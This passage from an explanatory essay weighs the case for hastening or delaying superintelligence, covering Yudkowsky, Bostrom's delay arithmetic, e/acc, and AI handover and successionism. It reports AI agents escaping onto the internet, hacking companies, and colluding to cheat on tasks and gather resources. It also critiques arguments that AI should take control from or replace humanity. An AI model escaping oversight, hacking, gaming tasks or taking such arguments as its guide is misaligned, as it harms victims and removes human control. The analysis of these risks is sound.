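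The argument also treats the weapon and the intelligence as separate inventions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI can neutralise all its rivals' defences cheaply and with little risk. In that case, whoever wins the race to superintelligence also has the superweapon, and its use may depend on the owner's conscience rather than the AI's.

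AI could also help people make older kinds of weapons before it can protect anyone from them. Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warnings of casualties "potentially in the millions or more", of AI-enabled authoritarianism and of the power of AI companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he doubted whether social and political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. Faster AI might therefore bring forward the kind of catastrophe Yudkowsky hoped it would prevent. Accelerationists can reply that the same systems would speed up vaccines and cyberdefence, but they have to show these defences would arrive in time.

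### What delay would change

Yudkowsky also thought waiting would achieve nothing. No safeguards would stop people from eventually creating a superintelligence, and within a million years evolution would produce one anyway. A later generation would face the same options, and by then many people now living would have died of old age. A long delay would also require coercion, which would push the key technologies into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

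The fact that a choice must be made within a million years is no reason to make it this decade, because later generations might have the same options and much better odds. A patient who must eventually have a dangerous operation may sensibly put it off for a year if surgeons are learning how to do it safely. A few years of thought had similarly shown Yudkowsky a problem he had not known he needed to solve. He wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be highly ethical, and that the invention of Friendly AI had made things more complicated.

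People do die during the delay, but the humanitarian argument already includes those deaths, so they are not an additional reason for haste. The delay serves a purpose if it makes a good outcome more likely, but Yudkowsky is right that it is wasted if everyone spends it building more data centres and nobody learns how to make AI safer.

His point about secrecy has held up better, and so has Vinge's about competition between countries. Amodei still worries that if his company did not build AI, authoritarian powers would. Axios quotes his view that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States. But the most capable systems now depend on large data centres, which are harder to hide than a few programmers. Both objections are therefore stronger against a pause in one country than against a slowdown that the leading companies and governments agree on and can check.

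### Greater minds and moral truth

The argument that Yudkowsky called his ultimate reason for being a singularitarian comes under the principle of Intelligence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People in the past got moral questions wrong because nobody had yet thought of the arguments that would have corrected them.
2. People today probably lack arguments that are just as important.
3. More intelligent minds would find those arguments.
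4. So people who want to do right should create more intelligent minds.

He believed that he would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years, and that at least as much remained to discover. The premise about the past is hard to deny, since many clever and educated people once defended slavery. But knowing what is right doesn't make people do it. A con artist may understand other people's feelings better than most and use that understanding to rob them. The argument that intelligence doesn't bring benevolence is also one of the main reasons for putting safety first.

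The argument also counts against haste. If people are missing moral arguments as important as any they have, one of those might show that creating a superintelligence is wrong, or that it should happen much later. Creating one may be impossible to undo, so someone who takes his own moral ignorance seriously would want to keep his options open. Yudkowsky also allowed that there might be no objective moral truth for greater minds to discover, and said that he would choose Apotheosis even then.

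Some people have turned the argument into a plan for AI to govern. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes "handover", in which people survive but let an AI decide the direction of civilisation. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose for itself and for humanity. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and points out that nobody has explained at what point most of humanity would consent.

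Her first doubt is serious. A superintelligence that had discovered a deep moral truth might tell people things they found monstrous, but so might one whose values had gone wrong. People who can't follow the argument have no obvious way to know which one they are dealing with. They could ask an AI for moral advice and judge its reasons for themselves, which would give them some of the benefit without handing over control.

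In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports AI handover. Amodei has said that neither he nor Anthropic does. Williams thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise.

### Replacing humanity

If more intelligent minds would be morally better, it may not matter whether people survive alongside them. Yudkowsky also considered a case in which everyone somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including singularitarians. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and suggested that it might still be a goal all humanity could share. It seemed to him much less pointless to die creating something better than to die of old age or in a nanotechnological war. But he found it far less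 attractive than Apotheosis, and meant it as a goal for a world in which nothing better was possible.

The comparison with old age is misleading because people who die of old age leave behind children, friends and most of the things they cared about, while the Shiva-Singularity leaves nobody. People who are willing to go extinct also have no right to make that choice for others.

Others now defend succession without treating it as a last resort. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", held in New York in September 2025. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He argued that if AI could carry the flame further and have kinds of experience that people cannot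 imagine, people should let it. The Google co-founder Larry Page expressed a similar view in 2015, when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to digital minds taking over.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and reward, has given the idea scientific prestige. In his abstract for *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urges people to embrace it with courage and pride. He told Patel in 2025 that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve. Patel answered that kinship was not enough, since people would worry about handing power even to future humans if they expected them to be Nazis. He thought people should at least try to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on, but he conceded that change should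 be voluntary, which would rule out a succession that most people reject.

Sutton has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He may well be right if they are conscious. But even if people had a duty to free AIs, they wouldn't necessarily have a duty to give them control of the planet.

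Vox's reporter objected that AI cannot be more valuable than people from a cosmic vantage point, because value is always value to someone. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to speak for the universe, but a conscious AI would also be someone. Whether replacing people with AI could be good depends partly on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, exterminating everyone to make room for better minds harms all the people who exist and benefits nobody who would have existed anyway. On an impersonal view that adds up well-being, it could be an improvement if the new minds were happy and numerous enough. Many people who care about future generations would still reject it, just as it would be wrong for parents to get rid of a child in order to have a happier one.

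Even on the impersonal view, the successors have to be worth having. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander asks whether they would be conscious, be separate individuals, and care about things like art and philosophy. If AIs only process information and feel nothing, replacing humanity with them would put out Faggella's flame. Nobody yet has a reliable test for whether an AI feels anything, so the argument cannot justify an irreversible replacement.

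Musk himself now seems readier to accept the idea. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", as Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system. Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Torres argued the same week, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), that the label leaves out too many people who deserve criticism. Many who reject replacement by AI still want posthumans to take over from biological humanity, provided that they themselves are transformed into those posthumans.

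*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation. AI risk is painful to think about, and believing that AI's replacement of humanity is heroic or inevitable makes it less painful. This may explain why the idea spreads, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

### Effective accelerationism

The effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, turned these ideas into a general argument for faster technological progress. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, using the name Beff Jezos, announced it on Twitter in May 2022. *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history of the movement in The New Atlantis, describes accelerationism as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley.

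*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from the work of another physicist, Jeremy England, on how matter adapts when energy flows through it. The *Notes* infer that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, useless heat). Life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and capitalism organises intelligent life to do it better still. According to the *Notes*, accelerationists should therefore follow this "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow. The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", because most free energy lies beyond the solar system and minds will need non-biological bodies to reach it.

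*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's equations but rejects this use of them. The equations apply to a system that gets energy from an outside force and can lose heat to its surroundings. The tendency to dissipate energy is only one of several terms that determine which state is more likely. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil, so the physics doesn't favor the tree for turning sunlight into heat. Mercury receives about as much total sunlight as Earth, turns it all into heat, and has no life. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the theory's conditions, because as far as anyone knows, nothing outside supplies it with energy.

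Even if the physics were right, the conclusion would not follow, because the fact that something is growing does not mean that it ought to grow. A reader of the *Notes* replied with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should feed younger living things. Activists face a further problem, because if thermodynamics makes the growth of intelligence inevitable, it does not need their help. If people can stop it, they need a reason other than thermodynamics to choose growth.

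An accelerationist could drop the physics and say that growth is good because it fills the universe with conscious life. This argument is much better, but energy use is a poor measure of consciousness. The *Notes* say that conscious intelligences would outcompete unconscious ones, but give no evidence. Cosmic growth also provides little reason to hurry. Yudkowsky thought the universe would stay habitable for a few hundred billion years, so a century's delay would use up less than a billionth of that time.

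The movement's economic argument does not depend on thermodynamics either. The *Notes* argue that no central authority can understand a complex society well enough to steer it, and that many competing experiments will find good uses for a technology faster than any regulator. Mother Jones reports that Verdon's account even advised people to invest in start-ups instead of giving to charity. There is a lot of truth in the case for experiment. If a thousand restaurants try a thousand menus, the bad ones close and the others learn from them. But this works because the rest of the town survives a bad restaurant. The same reasoning supports a free market in most uses of AI, but not in experiments that could kill the people who are supposed to learn from them.

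## Reasons to put safety before speed

People who want to hasten a singularity point to how much good it could do. That potential can also be a reason for caution, because a larger possible benefit means a larger loss if the singularity goes wrong. Bostrom made this argument with numbers three years after Yudkowsky published the *Principles*.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with what looks like an overwhelming case for speed. The stars are burning and nobody is using most of their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people living good lives, so every moment of delay costs lives that somebody might have lived. He estimated how many:

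1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second, which makes 10⁵⁵ in all.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ simulated people at once.
4. If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives.

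A century lasts about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, he also gives an estimate that assumes ten billion biological humans could live around each star. That makes 10²³ people and a loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives per second.

On either figure, reaching the stars one second sooner would create more lives than there are people on Earth today. Bostrom nevertheless thought it a mistake to conclude that people should hurry. A delay loses a small slice from the start of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that the future would last *T* years, all equally valuable, and that humanity has a probability *P* of getting it. Waiting *d* years to raise that probability by one percentage point changes the expected value from *P* × *T* to (*P* + 0.01) ×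 (*T* − *d*). The two are equal when

*d* = 0.01 × *T* / (*P* + 0.01)

Bostrom said that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. This is a safe estimate because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future would last just one billion years and humanity already had a 99% chance of getting it, the extra point would be worth a delay of ten million years. If the chance were only 50%, it would be worth a delay of nearly twenty million.

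The number of lives per second doesn't affect the conclusion, because it multiplies both sides equally. The supercluster could hold only a few billion people and the conclusion would be the same, provided that they lasted as long. The delays that people can actually cause last years or decades, far less than ten million years. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's first, second, third and fourth priority.

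He thought many people who aren't utilitarians should agree. They might value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness, as long as they add up these goods across people and don't count later ones for less. He allowed for some discounting of the future, but the argument works only if the discount rate is low. At a rate of 1% a year, raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% justifies a delay of only two years, however long the future lasts. There is a good reason not to discount people's welfare this way, because a broken leg will hurt as much in 2400 as it does now.

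### Why a superintelligence need not be kind

Bostrom's arithmetic supports slowing AI down only if hurrying makes a catastrophe more likely. The young Yudkowsky saw no such danger, because he expected a superintelligence to find out what was right and do it. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he later reconstructed the argument he had used in 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
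2. If it has none, no outcome is better than any other, so people lose nothing by acting as if it has one.
3. If it has one, the problem of finding it is probably too hard for humans, but a superintelligence could solve it.
4. So people should build a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what it should do would do it. When people objected that a superintelligent machine might wipe out humanity, he answered that either doing so would be right, or nothing was right and the objection had no force. This overlooked the possibility that killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway.

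The opposing claim, which Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a system can be extremely good at achieving almost any goal. For example, a chess program searches for the moves that score best. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will play just as skilfully to lose, because the same search works for either goal.

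Yudkowsky came to this view while trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalled comparing the effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and realising that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An AI's utility function, the ranking of outcomes that its designers or its training give it, determines which range it steers towards. He concluded that his 1997 AI design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run. This would have killed everyone, even though the AI would not have been hostile to them.

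Yudkowsky argued that a machine with bad goals would not correct them just because it became more intelligent. In his thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A machine that can rewrite itself has the same reason to keep its present goals, whatever they are. If he is right, the goals of the first self-improving AI could determine what happens for a very long time.

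These arguments show that an unkind superintelligence is possible. In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that AI being "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, since no species is automatically nice. He thought the argument needed a premise about how likely AIs are to be dangerous, and Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that only probabilities matter.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) claims that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. Supporters of this claim often argue that safe goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, and that almost any large project needs energy and materials that people are using. That is true, but AI companies train their models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, rather than picking goals at random. The probability of wrong goals therefore depends on how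 reliably this training produces the goals the companies intend, which can't be determined by counting possible goals.

The philosopher Steve Petersen is more hopeful. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he suggests that a machine that has to learn complex goals must also reason about them, and that this reasoning might lead it to take other people's goals into account. But someone about to create a superintelligence would want to be more confident that it will do so.

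### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Brian and Sabine Atkins co-founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky and funded it. The institute first aimed to develop AI quickly, but Yudkowsky was soon working on safety as well. *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the kind of design he thought would make an AI benevolent.

At first he added safety to the old plan. He still intended to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money, and he described Friendly AI as a precaution for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. He later thought that this had made his mistake harder to see, because someone who raises his estimate of being wrong from 10% to 20% never reaches a point where he has to throw out the plan.

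In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that in late 2002, after the insight about goals, he knew he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet." Until then he had feared that humanity might destroy itself before it built a superintelligence, but not that the superintelligence might fail. Now he saw that even the most careful project in the world could kill everyone. He compared the problem to an exam that isn't graded on a curve, where even the best student in the class can fail.

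Other AI researchers worried more about coming second. When Yudkowsky (2008) posted the essay, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a small group that insisted on solving the harder problem first would probably lose the race and make no difference to humanity's future. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know that your plan will have a good outcome. Yudkowsky added that programmers cannot attach safety to a finished AI as a module, because safety affects which designs they can use.

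Nesov is right that nobody benefits from winning a race to build something fatal. But Legg's objection is serious, because one group's restraint protects nobody if the others carry on. For caution to work, either the careful people must get ahead or everyone must slow down. Yudkowsky's institute spent about twenty years trying to get ahead, then switched to trying to slow everyone down.

### From research to public warning

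The institute made alignment its main subject around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about existential risk and clear thinking, and organised an annual Singularity Summit. In December 2012 it sold the summit and its own name to Singularity University, a business that taught executives about new technology, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI then concentrated on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, and in 2017 it began a programme that involved more engineering. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who was running MIRI, wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

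Even successful research would have helped only if the people building AI used it. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, then evaluating MIRI for donors, asked about MIRI's influence. Yudkowsky answered that he had never had much hope of walking up to a random AI project that was about to destroy the world and handing it some results. He was counting on a project that would already care far more about safety than any did at the time.

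For years Eliezer Yudkowsky saw little hope in the law. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he didn't see how any law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. But in 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in *Time* magazine. His colleagues at MIRI had changed their minds too. They had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). The release of ChatGPT had made politicians much more willing to listen. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described the new objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

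Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed. She argued that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that technical evidence would do more to persuade government advisers and the people who run AI companies. MIRI's leaders still wanted superintelligence, as the singularitarians of 2000 had, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built one. But they no longer believed that anyone knew how to build it safely.

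Yudkowsky and Soares called for a global ban on building superintelligence in their September 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people will lose control of a superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The book's title omits an important condition, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics: If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?*, that the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques".

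Reviewers disagreed about how well the book supports this claim. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts it but adds "probably" before "dies". *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the argument vague and completely abstract. The reviewer had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and why safety methods would fail. The "probably" makes little difference to Bostrom's arithmetic, because a single percentage point is enough. The complaint about detail matters more, because a general argument about minds can't show how likely today's methods are to fail.

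The same weakness is worse in MIRI's advertising. In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign called "Do Not Accept", with a film meant for cinemas. The film tells viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already know. A forum user, rcc (2026), complained in *rcc's Shortform* that it never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone.

### Whether caution would lower the risk

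Matthew Barnett, a researcher who favours faster AI development, denies that delay would make AI much safer. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he points out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects the same of AI. (Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter enormously.) In January he wrote that language models had become steadily better at doing what users want, and that he saw no evidence that their good behaviour was a pretence.

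Events over the next few months partly supported him. In *One Year Closer*, a retrospective on their book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in May and began hacking other companies in July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. As Barnett would predict, researchers learned a great deal from these incidents that they probably would not have learned from theory. But the incidents also show that a model's good behavior in conversation is a poor guide to what it will do as an agent.

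Learning from experience also takes time. One of Barnett's readers objected that people find it harder to adapt to a technology when it changes very fast, so Barnett's argument seems to support gradual progress. It gives much less support to a complete halt, because people can't learn from systems that nobody is running. Like the accelerationists' case for free experiment, it also fails for any system whose first serious failure could leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

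Bostrom calculated that one percentage point of safety is worth a very long delay, but not how long a delay it takes to gain one. MIRI's record is discouraging, since its researchers became more pessimistic after years of dedicated work on alignment. Supporters of delay can reply that hundreds of researchers now work on the problem and have real systems to study, so another year should achieve more than it would have in 2005. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

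### A short future or a bad one

Bostrom's figure of ten million years also depends on a future that lasts at least a billion years. If humanity survived the arrival of superintelligence but then faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction every year, its expected future would be only about a thousand years. Raising the chance of reaching that future from 50% to 51% would then be worth a delay of about twenty years. This still favours caution, but the case for it no longer outweighs every other concern.

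People usually reply that the risk of extinction would fall, because a single war or disease couldn't easily destroy a civilisation spread over thousands of stars, and a friendly superintelligence might prevent most disasters. This makes a very long future possible, and even a 10% chance of one keeps the expected length enormous. But the argument then relies on a future unlike anything people have experienced.

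A long future might also be a bad one. Bostrom assumed that the people in it would have lives worth living, and thought this a modest assumption because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could easily provide decent conditions. But it might not provide them for simulated minds, just as people today mostly don't treat farm animals well even though they could. If the future contained more misery than happiness, the same arithmetic would imply that preventing extinction makes things worse.

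Few longtermists conclude that extinction would be welcome. A miserable galactic empire would also be an existential catastrophe, because it would waste humanity's potential. Worry about bad futures therefore gives people a reason to care who controls a superintelligence and what its goals are, as well as whether anyone survives it, but it doesn't give them a reason to hurry.

### Whether AI successors would make up the loss

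Barnett's main objection is that Bostrom's argument fits asteroids much better than AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a planet with no intelligent life, whereas an AI that did so would still exist and could settle the galaxy. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the stars would still be used. He therefore thinks we should weigh those eight billion lives against the lives that AI could save, without counting the 10²³ possible future lives.

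That follows only if the AI's civilisation would be about as valuable as ours. In the comments, David Denkenberger pointed out that the two futures are so large that even a tiny difference in value between them would outweigh everything happening today. Barnett replied that people will probably lose control to AI eventually, so preventing a takeover now would only postpone it. Denkenberger answered that if humanity has even a 1% chance of keeping control, and an AI's future would be worthless, Bostrom's figure of ten million years falls to about a hundred thousand, still far longer than any delay people could arrange.

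This answers the claim that the difference would disappear, but an activist also has to know which future would be better. Barnett doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, since experts can't agree about the effects of housing policy over twenty years. If we had no idea whether people or AIs would make better use of the stars, the expected difference would be zero, even if the actual difference turned out to be large.

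We probably know a little more than that. Housing policies lose their influence because later governments change them, whereas Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi suggests that a superintelligence would protect its goals from change. If we knew that those goals had nothing to do with happiness, friendship or knowledge, we would have some reason to expect less of all three. But this reason depends on the claim that an AI's goals would be so alien, and a model that has learned from billions of pages of human writing may not be alien at all.

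Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, noted that terrorists might use AI to create a pathogen that killed everyone before machines could maintain themselves. The power stations would soon fail and the AI would stop too, leaving humanity with no successors. Bostrom's argument applies to that risk as fully as it does to an asteroid.

### People who may never exist

Nearly all the lives in Bostrom's calculation belong to people who will exist only if things go well. Many people feel that we owe these possible people nothing. A couple who decide not to have children haven't wronged the children they might have had, because those children never exist. By the same reasoning, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed but not for the trillions who would never be born.

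Someone who takes this view has to explain why it is wrong to conceive a child certain to live a short life in agony, since that child is also only a possible person until the parents act. If the child's misery counts against having it, a happy child's happiness would seem to count in favour. A defender can answer that the miserable child will exist and suffer, while a happy child whom nobody conceives misses nothing. This answer fits what most people think about having children, but it is hard to turn into a general theory.

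The view has stranger consequences for public policy. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, and the waste poisons a town three hundred years later. The decision also changes where people work and whom they meet, so by then the town is full of people who would never have been born otherwise. On a strict person-affecting view, the government has harmed none of them, provided their lives are still worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and many philosophers conclude from it that possible people must count for something.

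If future people count at all, their interests may outweigh nearly everything else. Bostrom's smaller figure is 10²³ biological people alive at a time. If each lives for a century, that makes 10³⁰ lives over a billion years. Even if each of them has only a billionth of the weight of a living person, together they count as much as 10²¹ living people, more than a hundred billion times the present population. Critics can fairly object that this reasoning would allow almost any sacrifice by people alive now for a slightly better chance of a future none of them will see. Some take that as a reason to reject adding up lives in this way.

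Bostrom didn't claim that everyone must accept the argument for putting safety before speed. He wrote that someone with a person-affecting view should still care a great deal about extinction, because it would kill everyone alive and end their chance of sharing in a very good future. But such a person also needs that future to arrive while people now living can still enjoy it, so they have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that many people alive today will die of old age during the wait.

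## Weighing deaths from delay against the risk of extinction

In 2003, Bostrom argued that one percentage point of safety was worth millions of years of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he took a person-affecting view, counting only people alive now, and estimated that the best delay for a safer superintelligence was usually less than ten years.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. Some critics of AI companies compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks surgery is a better comparison. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays healthy, while a patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation may have only months to live. The operation could kill him or give him many more years.

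### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. Without it, he assumes, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

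(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to stop, the limit would be 33%.

The general rule is to launch if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

*m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If the yearly risk of death is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so the rule compares the length and quality of life before and after the launch. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6% for a 1,400-year life and 67% for a 60-year life.

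At the 97% limit, people would gain almost nothing. Their life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but nearly all of them would die immediately. The rule identifies which gambles raise average life expectancy, without showing that people should take them.

It also assumes that success benefits everyone. If only one person in ten could get the new treatments, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the rule would allow a risk of up to 77%. But the other nine would be risking their lives for no extra years.

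### How long to wait

Few people want to rule out superintelligence forever, so the harder question is when to launch it. Waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but some people will die in the meantime.

Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by the same fraction every year. Call the risk at a given moment *P* and the rate at which it falls *k*. By waiting one more year, people gain in two ways. They reduce the risk by about *kP*, which is worth *kP*/*m*₁ years of life to each of them, and they live through the year itself. Against this, each person has a probability *m*₀ of dying during the year and missing the launch, which would have given them (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years on average. They should stop waiting when the gain equals the loss:

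*kP*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁

Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

Suppose that the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, to 45%, then 40.5%, and so on. Because the formula treats the fall as continuous, *k* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. People should therefore launch when the risk reaches 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. Getting there from 50% takes ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105 years, which is 9.4 years, the same as the figure in Bostrom's table. The formula for life expectancy in his appendix gives these results for other dates:

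| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | People still alive at launch | People who get the long life | Average years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 | 30% | 88% | 62% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 19% | 79% | 64% | 910 |
| 20 | 6% | 61% | 57% | 813 |
| 30 | 2% | 47% | 46% | 668 |

Waiting thirty years would make the launch 25 times safer, but it would leave people slightly worse off on average than launching at once, because more than half of them would die first.

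Raising the figure of 1,400 years has little effect on this date. If success let people live forever, the best wait would be 9.1 years instead of 9.4. Longer lives after success make it worse to die before the launch, but they make a failed launch worse by nearly the same proportion. If success gave people only 60 years, however, the best wait would be nearly twenty years.

The speed of safety research matters more. If the risk fell by 50% a year, four years would be enough. If it fell by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately, since waiting would achieve so little. Moderate progress therefore justifies a longer delay than either very fast or very slow progress. (One entry in the table looks like a slip. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but Bostrom's formula gives 31.)

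The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that everyone has a 2.5% risk of death each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The average person may well have about 40 years left, but most deaths come towards the end of that time, when people are old. With a more realistic death rate of 1% a year, which allows for today's population getting older, people should wait until the risk of extinction is about 8%. In the example, that takes 17 years instead of nine. The launch-or-never limit stays the same because it depends only on how long people live on average.

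Better medicine would also justify a longer wait. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait fifty years, since most people could expect to live that long. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change his answer more than most of the factors he models in detail.

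### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. The table below uses the same example, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
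| People are averse to gambling with their lives | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting makes people more cautious because most of the benefit lies far in the future. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, so the last thousand years of a very long life count for almost nothing. The launch-or-never limit on acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Even someone who refuses to discount other people's welfare may reasonably care less about their own life centuries from now than about their next year.

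The prospect of a better life makes people more impatient, but only up to a point. If life after the launch were ten times as good, the best wait at the same discount rate would be about four years. Even if it were infinitely good, people should wait more than three years, because a safer launch would improve their chances of reaching that life.

Few people would also accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom models this caution with a formula, based on studies in health economics, in which doubling the amount of life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. The coin toss is then worth 0.84 of the life a person already has, so they should refuse it. This caution is fairly mild, because a 1,400-year life still counts as 14 times as good as a 40-year one. Someone who thought the longer life only twice as good should reject any launch with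 a risk above 50%, if the alternative were never to launch.

### Fast development and a short pause

So far the model assumes that safety improves steadily. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use its help. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and cuts it to about 26%. After that, the risk falls too slowly to justify waiting longer.

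This is why he favours fast development followed by a short pause, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that AGI is five years away and that the risk falls by 5% a year in the meantime. If people could have AGI immediately, the best choice under his model would be to take it and pause for 1.3 years before launching. They would launch five years earlier than otherwise, but at a risk of 26% instead of 20%. On the reasoning of "Astronomical Waste", avoiding those six extra percentage points of risk would justify a delay of tens of millions of years.

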